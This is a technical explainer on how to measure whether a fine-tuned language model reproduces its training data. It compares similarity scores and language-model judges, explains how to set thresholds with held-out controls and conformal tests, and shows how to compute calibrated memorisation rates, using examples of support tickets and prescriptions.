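BERTScore compares embeddings token by token. Each token gets a vector that depends on the words around it. If $x_1,\dots,x_m$ are the vectors for the training answer and $y_1,\dots,y_n$ those for the reply, recall is

$$R_{\mathrm{BERT}}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_{j}\cos(x_i,y_j)$$

Recall matches each token of the training answer with the most similar token of the reply. Precision matches each token of the reply with the most similar token of the training answer, and the score usually reported is the $F_1$ of the two. Like cosine similarity, this score can in theory range from −1 to 1, but it rarely comes near −1. If the reply had "ibuprofen" where the training answer has "amoxicillin", it would earn partial credit because the two words are similar, whereas ROUGE-L would give no credit for that word.

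In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) found that, compared with human judgements, cosine similarity on embeddings of this kind understates how similar frequent words are, even when both texts contain the same word.

BERTScore-type measures can also be hard to interpret because their values are bunched together. Li and colleagues compared Llama 2 with Meditron 7B, a version trained further on medical texts. On clinical guidelines, the rate of 30-token matches rose from 1.23% to 10.48% and ROUGE-L rose from 0.200 to 0.279, while the BERT-based score rose from 0.668 to 0.711. A reader who saw only the BERT-based score would probably think little had changed.

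### A language model as judge

A developer can also use another language model as a judge of whether two answers mean the same thing. The result is a yes or no, or the share of yeses over several attempts. For the clinic, the developer could instruct the judge to accept a reply only if it names the same drug, dose and duration as the training answer. A competent judge should then accept the copy and the paraphrase and reject the swap. None of the formulas above can reliably do this.

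Wen, Ma and Liang (2026), in *Priced Guidance*, used such judges for a different purpose, to decide whether a generated research idea matched the idea of a real paper. Their looser judge required the same research direction and type of contribution. The stricter one also required the same central object and defining mechanism. It accepted one proposal that left out the target system's name, because the proposal described the same thing. To keep models from grading their own work, Wen and colleagues chose a judge that was not one of the models they tested.

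The stricter judge assessed each idea three times, and an idea was accepted if it passed at least once. In a memorisation test, this rule would inflate the number of matches. If the judge wrongly accepts 5% of non-matching replies on each attempt and its errors are independent, 14% of them will pass at least once in three attempts. Requiring a majority would be safer. The developer should also publish the judge's instructions, since they determine what counts as a match. Running the judge on another company's servers creates a privacy problem, because that company receives the confidential training answers.

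### One training answer or the whole training set

So far the program has compared each reply with the training answer to the same question. It could instead compare each reply with every training answer and keep the highest score. This finds leaks that the first method misses, such as a reply to one patient that contains another patient's prescription. It is also the only option if the model generates text without a training question, because there is no particular answer to compare it with.

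Comparing a reply with more training answers raises the chance of a false match. Suppose an unrelated training answer has a 0.01% probability of exceeding the threshold. If the program compares a reply with 10,000 such answers, and the comparisons are independent, the probability of at least one false match is 63%.

In practice, many training answers resemble one another, so the comparisons are not independent and the figure will differ. Even so, the highest score from 10,000 comparisons is never equivalent to the score from a single comparison.

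A text's closest match in a corpus can be fairly similar to it even when nothing has leaked. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* compared sentences from three training corpora with 10,000 other documents from the same corpus. The cosine similarity between a sentence and its most similar document averaged between 0.49 and 0.61, depending on the corpus and the embedding model.

Wang and Li (2025), in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, generated 1,000 texts from each fine-tuned model and recorded the highest cosine similarity between each text and any fine-tuning sample. They ran the same search on texts from the untuned model as a baseline. A developer who uses held-out questions as a control should likewise search the whole training set for replies to both the training questions and the held-out questions.

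### The case for embeddings

Barbero, Gu and colleagues argue in *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) that word-based scores miss most of what a model reproduces. They studied OLMo 2 13B, whose developers fine-tuned it on about 939,000 question-and-answer pairs and published the data. They let the model generate both questions and answers, rather than asking it the training questions, and searched the training set for the nearest match.

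For 100,000 of these generations, they computed the highest Levenshtein and Indel similarities. Hardly any exceeded 0.9, the cut-off they took from earlier work. They then generated a million samples and scored them with a Google embedding model, using a cut-off of 0.95. They found far more matches and estimate that string matching undercounts the extractable data by at least a factor of ten.

Levenshtein similarity can be much lower than embedding similarity even when a model nearly repeats a training sample. In one case, the model generated a multiple-choice problem about the value of $12^3\times 6^4\div 432$, and the training set contains the same problem with the same correct option and nearly the same working. Four of the five answer options and a few words of formatting differ. The embedding score is 0.986, but the Levenshtein similarity is only 0.699. In another case, the model reproduced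 a question about a bank loan almost word for word and gave the right answer. The training sample also contained answer options and a line of reasoning, so string matching gave 0.43, compared with 0.97 for the embedding. Barbero and colleagues also found a length bias, with longer generations consistently getting lower Levenshtein scores.

These examples are convincing evidence that a low string score does not rule out reproduction. The tenfold estimate is less certain because it depends on both cut-offs, and Barbero and colleagues chose the 0.95 cut-off by reading sample pairs. They also report no control with held-out data, so it is unclear how many matches a model would produce by writing new problems in a familiar style.

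Some pairs above the cut-off seem to score high because they share wording, even though their numbers differ. In one generated problem, Emily was 54 inches tall and grew four inches more than her brother, so she is now 60 inches tall. In the nearest training sample, Emily was 55 inches tall and has a sister instead, and the answer is 61. This pair has an embedding score of 0.95. Another pair scores 0.97 because both texts give the same instructions for rounding numbers to powers of two, although the lists of numbers are entirely different.

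At the lower end, a question about which musical contains "September Song" scores 0.75 against a passage about "Send In the Clowns". A problem about the number of days until a project deadline has an embedding score of 0.85 against one about the hours a professor spends grading, although the two have little in common beyond being word problems about professors and projects.

Barbero and colleagues were mainly concerned with the commercial value of training data. If a competitor wants to train a model in arithmetic, a problem with a new height for Emily is as useful as the original. To test this, they fine-tuned a smaller OLMo 2 model on about 930,000 samples generated in this way. It came close to the original model on most benchmarks but did clearly worse at following instructions, scoring 0.50 against 0.66. This shows that the generated data is useful, but not that the model had memorised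 particular samples, since good new problems would also be useful. Barbero and colleagues consider verbatim or near-verbatim matching appropriate for something like a credit card number, and the drug and dose in a patient's prescription are a similar case.

### Similar meaning without memorisation

Cooper and colleagues, citing the work on OLMo 2, explain that memorisation research mostly uses simple measures of textual difference because it is hard to design a score for meaning that detects memorisation without also detecting generalisation. As with "Paris", a correct medical answer means the same as the training answer whether or not the model memorised it.

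Some evidence also suggests that memorisation depends more on wording than on meaning. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, planted 100-token sequences in training data together with altered copies. They used membership inference to measure how much the altered copies strengthened the model's memory of the original. In two of the models they tested, a copy with 10% of its tokens replaced had 60% to 65% of the effect of an exact copy. Replacements that preserved the meaning increased this effect only marginally. This result favours scores based on shared words, but the experiment tested how memories form, and a chat model might still express a memorised prescription in new words. Only a score that recognises paraphrases would find it.

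The choice of score can change the apparent effect of a safeguard. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) adjusted the internal activations of Pythia-2.8B to suppress memorised text. At one setting, exact reproduction fell, but the share of outputs that had no exact match but a cosine similarity above 0.8 rose from 30.7% to 35.6%. Some of these may be former exact copies with a few words changed. The paper warns that this measure can't distinguish leaked information from legitimate similarity.

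A more basic objection is that cosine similarity may not measure similarity at all. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) proves this for a simple type of recommendation model, which predicts a user's interest in an item by multiplying their vectors. With one common training method, stretching any coordinate of the item vectors and shrinking the same coordinate of the user vectors by the same factor changes the cosines between items but not the predictions. For example, the item vectors (1, 1) and (1, 0) have a cosine of 0.71. Stretching their first coordinate tenfold raises it to 0.995, and shrinking it tenfold lowers it to 0.10. Since the predictions are the same in all three cases, they can't be used to decide which cosine is right.

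Steck and colleagues expect similar or worse problems in deep neural networks but did not prove it. One of their remedies is to train the model for cosine similarity, which developers of text embedding models often do, so the proof is not a reason to dismiss text embeddings altogether. The diabetes phrases, with scores from 0.56 to 0.97, are more direct evidence that the choice of model matters.

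A developer who looks only at a summary of the scores can miss leaks. Ganev and De Cristofaro (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics*, examined tests that companies use to certify synthetic data, meaning artificial tables modelled on real records. The tests measure the distance from each artificial record to the nearest real one. A dataset passes if a summary figure, such as the average or the 5th percentile, is no worse than for held-out records. Ganev and De Cristofaro built a dataset that passed every test even though it contained almost exact copies of all the unusual training records, hidden among a huge number of identical, harmless records.

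They also recovered between 78% and 100% of the unusual records in five datasets, but they needed repeated access to the test results as well as the generator. An outsider who can only chat with a fine-tuned model does not have that access, and distances between table rows are not the same as similarities between sentences. The problem with summary figures still applies to text, however. Five of 500 support tickets could be copied verbatim while the average similarity is 0.30, and the low scores of the other tickets do not protect the customers in those five.

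## Choosing the similarity threshold

To find five copied tickets among 500, a developer has to judge each pair separately, which requires a threshold. Moving the threshold changes how many pairs the test flags and can change which of two models looks worse. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) gave nine chat models the first 40% of each of 30 riddles from the internet and told them to continue word for word. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reproduced the rest exactly for 20% of the riddles and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for 13%. With a ROUGE-L threshold of 0.8 instead of an exact match, the rates were 27% for GPT-4.1 and 43% for Gemini.

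### Fixed cut-offs

Researchers often pick a round number and apply it to every sample. Fascendini and colleagues call a score of 0.8 or more "near-verbatim" and give no reason for the figure. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* uses a Levenshtein threshold for each of its two datasets and a third threshold for cosine similarity, all chosen by reading examples.

In *DeepResearch Arena*, Wan, Yang and colleagues (2025) needed a threshold to check whether eight models had already seen the tasks in a new benchmark for research agents. They gave each model the first half of a task and compared its reply with the second half. Their similarity score is 40% character-level similarity, 40% cosine similarity between weighted word counts, and 20% word overlap.

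| Source | Score | Threshold | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* | Levenshtein similarity | 0.75 or 0.80, depending on the dataset | Manual inspection |
| *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* | Cosine similarity | 0.85 | Manual inspection |
| Barbero and colleagues | Levenshtein and Indel similarity | 0.9 | Earlier work |
| Barbero and colleagues | Cosine similarity | 0.95 | Reading sample pairs |
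| Fascendini and colleagues | ROUGE-L $F_1$ | 0.8 | None |
| Wan and colleagues | Composite of three scores | 0.7 | Two earlier studies |

Wan and colleagues cite two studies, the GPT-2 extraction work by Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues and a paper by Lehman and colleagues on models trained on clinical notes. According to Wan and colleagues, both report that similarity scores of 0.7 or more often correspond to memorised text. But both predate the composite score by about four years, and Wan and colleagues chose its weights heuristically, so neither study can show what a composite score of 0.7 means.

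The choice of threshold matters because no model exceeded 0.7 on any of the 100 tasks tested, and the paper presents this as strong evidence that the benchmark is free from contamination. In the one example it prints, the withheld half of the task has 153 characters. The limit of 500 tokens allows replies of about 2,000 characters. If a reply of that length contained the withheld half word for word, its character-level similarity would be at most $2\times153/(153+2000)=0.14$. Even with perfect scores on the other two parts, the composite would reach only $0.4\times0.14+0.4+0.2=0.66$. A model could therefore repeat the missing text in full and still score below the threshold. Running the test on text that the models had certainly memorised would have revealed this problem.

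Reading example pairs is a better way to choose a threshold than borrowing one from elsewhere, but it shows only how similar pairs with a given score look. The choice should depend on how often a model reaches a score such as 0.85 on texts it never trained on, which has to be measured by testing the model on such texts.

The same threshold can also give different results on different scores. The clinic's swapped prescription scores 0.83 on ROUGE-L and 0.59 on BLEU, so a threshold of 0.75 flags it on ROUGE-L but not on BLEU. Within a single score, the effect of a threshold depends on the answer's length. Changing one word of a five-word answer lowers its ROUGE-L recall to 0.80, while a 50-word answer drops to 0.80 only after ten words change.

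The choice of threshold should also depend on the number of completions sampled. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* samples an average of 100 completions per topic for roughly 400 topics, with more for the promising ones, and counts a training question as extracted if any completion matches it. A threshold of 0.75 is much easier to exceed by chance with about 40,000 completions than with one.

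### Why unmemorised answers score high

A model's answer can match a training answer even if the model didn't memorize that pair. The simplest cause is a question with one correct answer that the model could already answer before fine-tuning, such as the capital of France. The model can also learn a fact from other training pairs. If 40 tickets include the fact that the reset button needs twelve seconds, the model will probably repeat it in reply to the 41st, whether or not that ticket was in the training set.

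Stock phrases can raise the similarity score even though they contain no private information. Fascendini and colleagues had this problem when choosing how much of each riddle to reveal. After the first 60% of the words, the rest was mostly a closing question such as "How is that possible?", which a model can guess from knowing the genre, so they revealed 40%. Stock phrases can also inflate the scores of support answers. If 30 of the 40 words in a training answer are a standard greeting and sign-off, a model that reproduces only those 30 words has a ROUGE-L recall of 0.75.

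House style can also raise the similarity score of a wrong answer. A model that has learnt to answer in full sentences and reuse the question's words scores 0.80 on the question about Carmen Montenegro even when it names the wrong genre, enough to reach the riddle study's threshold.

A model can reproduce even a long passage exactly without having memorized it. Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier, in *Guess or Recall?*, studied passages that the Pythia models complete exactly for 32 tokens when given the previous 32. One is a block of drawing code in which each line repeats the one before it with the numbers raised by one. It appears only twice in the training data, and a competent model could continue it without having seen it. An exact-match test does not distinguish this passage from another in the study, which comes from a news article that appears 783 times.

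Dentan and colleagues call a completion a guess if the passage follows such a template, or if its two halves score at least 0.5 against each other on ROUGE-L or on ROUGE-3, which counts shared three-word runs. They call all other completions recall. This is another fixed cut-off, but they checked the resulting classes against separate evidence. They trained small neural networks to classify passages using only Pythia's attention weights, which show how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. The networks sorted passages into guessed, recalled and unmemorised, with an $F_1$ score of 89.0% on the hardest class. With an earlier four-class scheme, the equivalent score was 64.7%. Four classes are harder to tell apart than three, but the gap remains after correcting for chance. This suggests that the model produces guessed and recalled passages in different ways, although the experiment used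 general text and code, not fine-tuned answers.

Near-duplicates are a harder case. Suppose five training tickets all tell the customer to ring Dana Whitlock on extension 4471. If one were removed, the model would probably still give the number, so a flag on that ticket is a false positive if the question is whether the model memorised that particular record. But the number did come from the training data, so Cooper and colleagues count a near-duplicate of a training text as part of the training data. This convention is more useful for a privacy check, and the developer can treat the five tickets as one group.

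### What the two baselines remove

The untuned model and the held-out questions both help estimate how high a pair would have scored if it had not been in the training set, but they account for different causes of a high score.

| Cause of a high score | Untuned model, training questions | Fine-tuned model, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Facts the model already knew | Removes it for each pair | Removes it on average |
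| Common stock phrases | Removes it | Removes it |
| House style learnt in fine-tuning | Does not remove it | Removes it |
| Facts learnt from other training pairs | Does not remove it | Removes it on average |
| Near-duplicates in the training set | Does not remove it | Depends on how the developer divided the data |

The developer can ask the untuned model the same question and discount the pair if the model already answers "Paris". Held-out questions are different questions, so they can't show which pairs to discount, but they capture everything that fine-tuning taught the model in general.

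An invented case shows how to combine them. A developer records these average similarity scores:

| | Training questions | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Fine-tuned model | 0.78 | 0.74 |

With only the left column, fine-tuning seems to have added 0.23 of memorisation. But the score on held-out questions also rose, by 0.19, and the model never saw those answers. That part must come from general learning such as house style and product knowledge. The remainder is specific to the training samples:

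$$(0.78-0.55)-(0.74-0.55)=0.04$$

The untuned model's equal scores suggest that the two sets of questions are about equally hard. If it had scored 0.60 on the training questions and 0.55 on the held-out ones, the result would be $0.18-0.19=-0.01$. The gap of 0.04 between the fine-tuned scores would then be no evidence of memorisation, because the training questions would have been easier from the start.

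An average increase of 0.04 can hide a serious leak. The average is the same whether all 500 tickets score 0.04 higher than they otherwise would, or 40 tickets score 0.5 higher and the other 460 are unchanged. To find those 40, the developer has to compare individual scores with the whole range of held-out scores.

### A threshold with a known false-positive rate

Cooper and colleagues turn this comparison into a formal procedure, which they call a conformal test. Conformal methods are statistical techniques that rely on how a new value ranks among comparable ones. For question-and-answer pairs, the test has five steps.

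1. The developer fixes the whole procedure in advance: the model, the prompt format, the decoding method, the number of attempts, the similarity score and the false-positive rate $\alpha$ that is acceptable.
2. The developer puts $N$ held-out questions $w_1,\dots,w_N$ to the fine-tuned model and scores the replies against their reference answers. These are the controls.
3. The developer scores a training pair $s$ in exactly the same way.
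4. The developer counts the controls that score at least as high as $s$ and computes a p-value:

$$\hat p(s)=\frac{1+\#\{i:\mathrm{score}(w_i)\ge \mathrm{score}(s)\}}{N+1}$$

5. The test flags $s$ if $\hat p(s)\le\alpha$.

A small p-value means that hardly any held-out pair scores as high. The last two steps are equivalent to setting a threshold. With

$$K=\lfloor \alpha(N+1)\rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number, the threshold is the $K$-th highest control score, and the test flags pairs that score strictly above it.

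Suppose the internet provider has 699 tickets, draws 199 at random as controls and fine-tunes on the other 500. For $\alpha=0.05$, $K=\lfloor 0.05\times200\rfloor=10$. The ten highest control scores are 1.00, 0.97, 0.96, 0.95, 0.94, 0.92, 0.91, 0.91, 0.90 and 0.89, so the threshold is 0.89. The router ticket scores 0.93. Five controls score at least as high, so its p-value is $6/200=0.03$ and the test flags it. A ticket that scores exactly 0.89 has a p-value of $11/200=0.055$, so the test does not flag it.

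The developer had planned to use a threshold of 0.80. If 24 of the 199 controls score above that, about 12% of unseen tickets would be flagged, more than twice the accepted rate.

The guarantee follows from a simple argument. Imagine that the training pair is really no different from a held-out one. Then its score is one of 200 comparable scores, and it is equally likely to take any rank among them. The chance that it lands in the top ten is 10 in 200, or 5%. In general, the chance of flagging such a pair is at most

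$$\alpha_N=\frac{K}{N+1}\le\alpha$$

The value $\alpha_N$ is the false-positive rate that can be certified with $N$ controls. It moves in steps of $1/(N+1)$, so the lowest nonzero rate with 199 controls is 0.5%. If the target were 0.4%, $K$ would be 0 and the test could never flag anything. Certifying 0.1% takes at least 999 controls.

This argument requires the scores to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint probability. It assumes nothing about the shape of their distribution or what they measure. Cooper and colleagues apply the test to the probability that a model produces an exact passage, but it works equally well with ROUGE-L, cosine similarity or a judge model's verdict. The developer has to calibrate each score separately, and cannot try several and report the one with the most flags, because the choice would then depend on the results.

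A developer who draws the controls at random before fine-tuning makes them exchangeable by design. Most researchers who study memorisation lack this advantage, because they investigate another company's finished model and have to look for texts that probably weren't in its training data.

Short answers often get identical scores. The formula counts every tie against the training pair, which keeps the false-positive rate within its limit. If at least ten of the 199 held-out answers score 1.00, the threshold is 1.00 and no training pair can exceed it. This is right for a dataset full of questions like the one about Paris, where a perfect score is weak evidence of memorisation. But the test would also miss a memorised customer number in the same dataset.

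To get round this, the developer can subtract the untuned model's similarity from the fine-tuned model's for each pair, controls and training pairs alike, and use the gain as the score. An answer that both models give, such as "Paris", then has a gain of 0, while a customer number that the untuned model could not have learned may have a gain close to 1. The conformal argument still applies because the developer fixes this score in advance.

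### Short and long matches on Wikipedia

Cooper and colleagues tried the test on OLMo 2 32B. They drew 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated between January 2021 and the model's training cut-off in December 2023, and 5,000 control passages from entries dated 2024. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether greedy decoding reproduced the next 10 or 50 tokens.

| Length of the match | Training passages reproduced | False-positive floor |
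|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

The floor is the certified rate $\alpha_N$ at which the same procedure flags text that the model could not have memorised. Someone who tested only training passages would have attributed all 7.54% for 10-token matches to memorisation. For 50-token matches, the floor is close to zero. It comes from a single control, which turned out to contain text from before the cut-off.

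Cooper and colleagues then repeated the greedy test for every length from 1 to 50 tokens. At one token, the length of an answer like "Paris", the model was correct for 65% of training passages and 58% of controls, so a correct short answer is weak evidence of memorisation. The model was continuing Wikipedia prose, though, so the percentages would differ for answers to questions.

Greedy matching has no threshold to choose, because a passage either matches or does not. Cooper and colleagues therefore also computed the probability of each exact continuation and calibrated a threshold at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. With 5,000 controls, $K$ is 5, so the threshold is the fifth-highest probability among the controls. For 10-token continuations it was 0.95, because the model gave some unseen continuations a probability near 1. For 50-token continuations it was 0.0000089. A fixed threshold of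 0.5 would be too low for 10-token continuations and far too high for 50-token ones.

Controlling for false positives also reversed the comparison between lengths. In the greedy test, the model reproduced ten times as many short continuations as long ones, because longer text is harder to reproduce. But a long match is much stronger evidence of memorisation. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and after subtracting that rate, evidence of memorisation remained for 2.64% of the 50-token continuations and 1.06% of the 10-token ones.

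A developer whose dataset mixes one-word answers with long paragraphs should calibrate a separate threshold for each length group. The short held-out answers would raise a single threshold so high that it would miss copied paragraphs. Each group needs enough controls of its own. With 50 controls in each of four groups, the lowest false-positive rate the developer can certify for any group is about 2%.

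### Controls that do not match

The guarantee depends on the quality of the controls, which can fail in two ways with opposite effects. They may contain text that was in the training data, or they may differ from the training pairs in a way that affects the score.

Twelve of the 5,000 Wikipedia controls contained older text that the date filter had missed. Two of them were the highest-scoring controls, and Cooper and colleagues found the other ten in an exhaustive manual check aided by an AI agent. Ten of the twelve were at the top of the ranking, where they raised the threshold. At the strictest setting, $K=1$, the highest-scoring control alone sets the threshold. Removing the twelve increased the measured memorisation rate at that setting about sevenfold, from 0.44% to 3.06%.

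Contamination makes the test miss memorised samples but does not produce false alarms. In a support dataset, it could happen if a customer sent the same question twice and a random split put one ticket in the training set and the other among the controls. The model could then reproduce the held-out answer from memory. Keeping all of a customer's tickets on the same side of the split prevents most of these cases, and a search for near-duplicates catches others. Since tickets from one customer may get similar scores, the developer should then use only one ticket per customer to keep the controls comparable.

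When answers are short, filtering out contaminated controls can remove too many of them. Cooper and colleagues left their controls unfiltered when comparing across lengths, because almost every continuation of one or two tokens appears somewhere in the older text. If a developer discards every held-out pair whose answer also occurs in the training set, they will lose "Paris" and most other predictable answers. Those controls are needed to show how often the model is right without having memorised the pair. A safer rule is to discard a control only if a training pair closely matches both its question and its answer.

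A mismatch between controls and training pairs is more dangerous if the controls are harder. Suppose the provider uses the newest tickets as controls, and many of them concern a router that came out after the other tickets were written. The model will answer them badly, the threshold will be too low, and the test will flag ordinary answers to questions about older routers. The certified 5% would still be correct for tickets about the new router, but it would not be reliable for the others. Comparing the untuned model's scores on both sets can reveal this mismatch, although equal averages do not prove that the sets match.

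Sometimes no well-matched controls exist. Cooper and colleagues give the example of the Sherlock Holmes stories, which are almost certainly in the training data of large models, and Arthur Conan Doyle can't write new ones. Evaluators can compare the stories with other mysteries that the model wasn't trained on, but this supports a weaker conclusion, and they should report which controls they used. A developer who has already fine-tuned on every available ticket has the same problem. They can use tickets that arrive later, or new ones that staff write in the same style, as long as they describe how these differ from the training tickets.

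### What the guarantee covers

The 5% is an average over all the sets of controls the developer might have drawn. Any particular set gives a threshold somewhat too high or too low. If the scores are independent and there are no ties near the threshold, the true false-positive rate follows a $\mathrm{Beta}(K,N-K+1)$ distribution, which is narrower with more controls. With 199 controls and $K=10$, the true rate lies between about 2.4% and 8.4% in 95% of draws. In the Wikipedia experiment, with a certified rate of 0.1%, the range is 0.032% to 0.205%, and the true rate exceeds the certified one in 44% of draws.

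False positives add up when many pairs are tested. If the model had memorised none of the 500 training tickets, a false-positive rate of 5% would still produce 25 flags on average. This is acceptable if someone then reads the flagged pairs, but the flags alone are not enough evidence to tell 25 customers that the model memorised their records.

The strictest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the accepted error rate by the number of pairs. Keeping the chance of any false flag among 500 pairs below 5% would require an error rate of 0.01% for each pair, and establishing a rate that low takes 9,999 controls. Cooper and colleagues consider this impractical for memorisation tests.

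The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false flags among all flags. The developer sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $r$ for which the $r$-th p-value is at most $r\delta/J$, where $J$ is the number of pairs and $\delta$ the accepted share. The procedure then flags the first $r$ pairs. With 199 controls, the smallest possible p-value is 0.005, which a pair gets only if it outscores every control. For 500 pairs and $\delta=0.1$, the procedure therefore flags nothing unless at least 25 pairs outscore every control. The known guarantee for p-values from shared controls requires independent scores, with either no ties or ties broken at random, so short answers need extra care because their scores can tie.

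How strict the threshold should be depends on who uses the result. Cooper and colleagues favour very low false-positive rates because memorisation researchers consider overclaiming worse than underclaiming. For a developer about to release a model, missing a patient record may be much worse than spending an hour reading harmless answers. A false-positive rate of 5% or even 10% can be sensible for that developer, if they report it next to the number of flags. In both cases, a score below the threshold is not evidence that the model has not memorised the pair.

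### Comparing an answer with the same answer after other questions

A developer without suitable held-out questions can use a different kind of baseline, the prior-aware metric of Tiwari and colleagues. It needs only the fine-tuned model and a sample of training prompts, and compares how probable an answer is after its own question with how probable it is after others. For a prompt $p$ and its continuation $s$, the metric counts the pair as memorised if

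$$P(s\mid p)>m\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{P(s\mid p)}{P(s)}>n$$

The first condition requires that the model is likely to produce $s$. The ratio in the second condition measures how strongly $s$ depends on this prompt. By Bayes' rule, this ratio equals $P(p\mid s)/P(p)$, so a high value means that seeing $s$ makes this prompt much more probable. A phrase that the model is likely to produce after any prompt has a ratio near 1.

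Computing $P(s)$ exactly would require every possible prompt, so Tiwari and colleagues draw $c$ prompts at random from the training data and average the probability of $s$ after each one. They prove that this estimate is correct on average and that its variance is at most $1/(4c)$. That limit is too loose to be of much use for rare answers. With 1,000 prompts, it allows a standard error of about 0.016, while the true average for a customer's phone number may be far below 0.001. The estimated ratio can then be off by a large factor, although it will usually still be large enough to pass.

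On the support tickets, the metric would separate stock phrases from specific details. Suppose "Thank you for contacting support" has a probability of 90% after its own question and averages 80% after others. The ratio is 1.1, so the phrase does not count as memorised. The full router answer has a probability of 23% after its own question. If it averages 0.01% after others, the ratio is 2,300.

However, the metric can misclassify general knowledge as memorised. A fine-tuned model might give "Paris" a probability of 95% after the question about France and 0.1% on average after other training questions. The ratio is 950, so the pair counts as memorised even though the untuned model could already answer the question. The metric detects continuations that are common across prompts but not general knowledge that answers only one question, so the untuned model is still needed for question-and-answer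 data.

Tiwari and colleagues checked the metric by comparing it with counterfactual memorisation. They retrained a small model for each of 50 passages from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, leaving out only one combination of prompt and name each time. Each passage ends in a name, ranging from "United States of America", which occurs about 500 times, to "Starlicide", which occurs once. The two measures had a correlation of 0.71.

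This correlation is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. Both measures subtract a baseline from the logarithm of $P(s\mid p)$ in the original model, and only the baselines differ. Some correlation would therefore appear even if the baselines were unrelated. Tiwari and colleagues describe the experiment as a proof of concept.

They also applied the metric to a public set of extraction challenges in which every passage occurs only once in the training data. About 40% of those passages were statistically common, so a developer can't assume that a ticket is distinctive just because it has no exact duplicate.

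The prior-aware metric still requires someone to choose the thresholds $m$ and $n$. If held-out pairs are available, the developer can use the conformal test to set $n$ by computing the same ratio for each held-out pair and taking the $K$-th highest value. The metric also requires access to token probabilities and covers only one exact wording of each answer, so it can't replace a similarity score when a model paraphrases its answers.

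## The share of samples flagged as high-risk

Suppose the internet provider asks its fine-tuned model all 500 training questions and uses a threshold calibrated on held-out questions to give a 5% false-positive rate. The test flags 60 pairs, so the flagged share is 12%. This does not mean that the model has memorised 12% of its training data, or that 12% of its replies to customers leak someone's record.

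### Training samples or generated answers

The 12% is a share of the training samples. When given the exact training question, the model reproduced 12 of every 100 tickets closely enough to exceed the threshold. A developer can also measure the share of generated answers by collecting a model's answers in ordinary use and counting how many match something in the training set. If customers ask the provider's model 20,000 questions in a month and 40 replies match, that share is 0.2%.

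Both percentages can be correct for the same model. If the 40 replies all repeat the same three tickets, customers have seen 0.6% of the training set. The share of generated answers also falls whenever customers ask more unrelated questions, although this doesn't make any ticket safer. The share of training samples doesn't depend on customer traffic, but it assumes that someone asks the training question, which may never happen.

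The share of training samples flagged as high-risk matters more to a customer whose ticket is in the training set. The share of generated answers is more useful to a company that wants to know how often its product outputs copied text. A figure such as "12% memorisation" is ambiguous without its denominator.

### The calibrated rate

Cooper and colleagues define a calibrated memorisation rate,

$$M = G - \mathrm{FPR}$$

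where $G$ is the share of training samples that score above the threshold and FPR is the share of comparable unseen samples that do. For the support tickets, $M$ is 12% − 5% = 7%, or 35 of the 500 pairs. If the model had memorised nothing, the test would still be expected to flag 25.

The threshold makes a large difference. About 12% of the held-out tickets scored above 0.80, the provider's original threshold, so sixty flags at that threshold would give a calibrated rate of about zero.

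With well-matched controls, the calibrated rate is a lower bound on how much the model has memorised, because a model can memorise a pair and still give an answer that scores below the threshold. The rate can also be negative. If the test had flagged only 15 pairs, the rate would be 3% − 5% = −2%, and this threshold would give no evidence of memorisation.

Subtracting 25 from 60 does not identify which 35 flags the developer should worry about. The 25 is an estimate of how many pairs would have scored this high anyway, and the model may have memorised some of those too. Cooper and colleagues make the same point about their Wikipedia test, where the false-positive rate was about a quarter of the flagged share, but they do not claim that any particular passage the model reproduced was unmemorised.

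The developer needs more evidence to judge a single flag. A flag is more convincing if the pair outscores all 199 held-out tickets than if it barely passes. It is also more convincing if the answer contains a customer's phone number than if the untuned model gives the same answer.

### False flags among many tests

A false-positive rate of 5% means that the test flags at most 5% of unmemorised pairs on average. It does not mean that 5% of the flags are false. That share depends on how many pairs the test flags in total:

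| Flags among 500 pairs | Flags expected without memorisation | Share of all flags |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 25 | 83% |
| 60 | 25 | 42% |
| 250 | 25 | 10% |

The guarantee for each pair is the same in all three rows. A developer who wants to limit the share of flags that are false needs a procedure that uses all the p-values together, such as Benjamini–Hochberg.

The number of false flags also varies more than one might expect, because all 500 pairs share one threshold. If the held-out tickets happen to score low, the threshold is too low for every pair at once. Cooper and colleagues cite a result by Bates and colleagues that, for independent scores without ties, the correlation between false flags on any two unmemorised pairs is $1/(N+2)$, where $N$ is the number of controls. With 199 controls this is only 0.005, but it adds up over 500 pairs. The standard deviation of the number of false flags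 becomes

$$\sqrt{500\times0.05\times0.95\times\left(1+\frac{499}{201}\right)}\approx 9.1$$

instead of the 4.9 one would get by treating the pairs as unrelated. If the model had memorised nothing, the test would therefore flag roughly 10 to 45 pairs in 95% of repetitions. Sixty flags are strong evidence that the model memorised some of the tickets. Thirty-five flags would not be, even though the calibrated rate would be 2%.

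### Sampling error

If the 500 tickets are the whole training set, the raw share of 12% has no sampling error. The calibrated rate is still uncertain because its threshold comes from only 199 controls. The true false-positive rate probably lies between 2.4% and 8.4%, which puts the calibrated rate between 3.6% and 9.6%.

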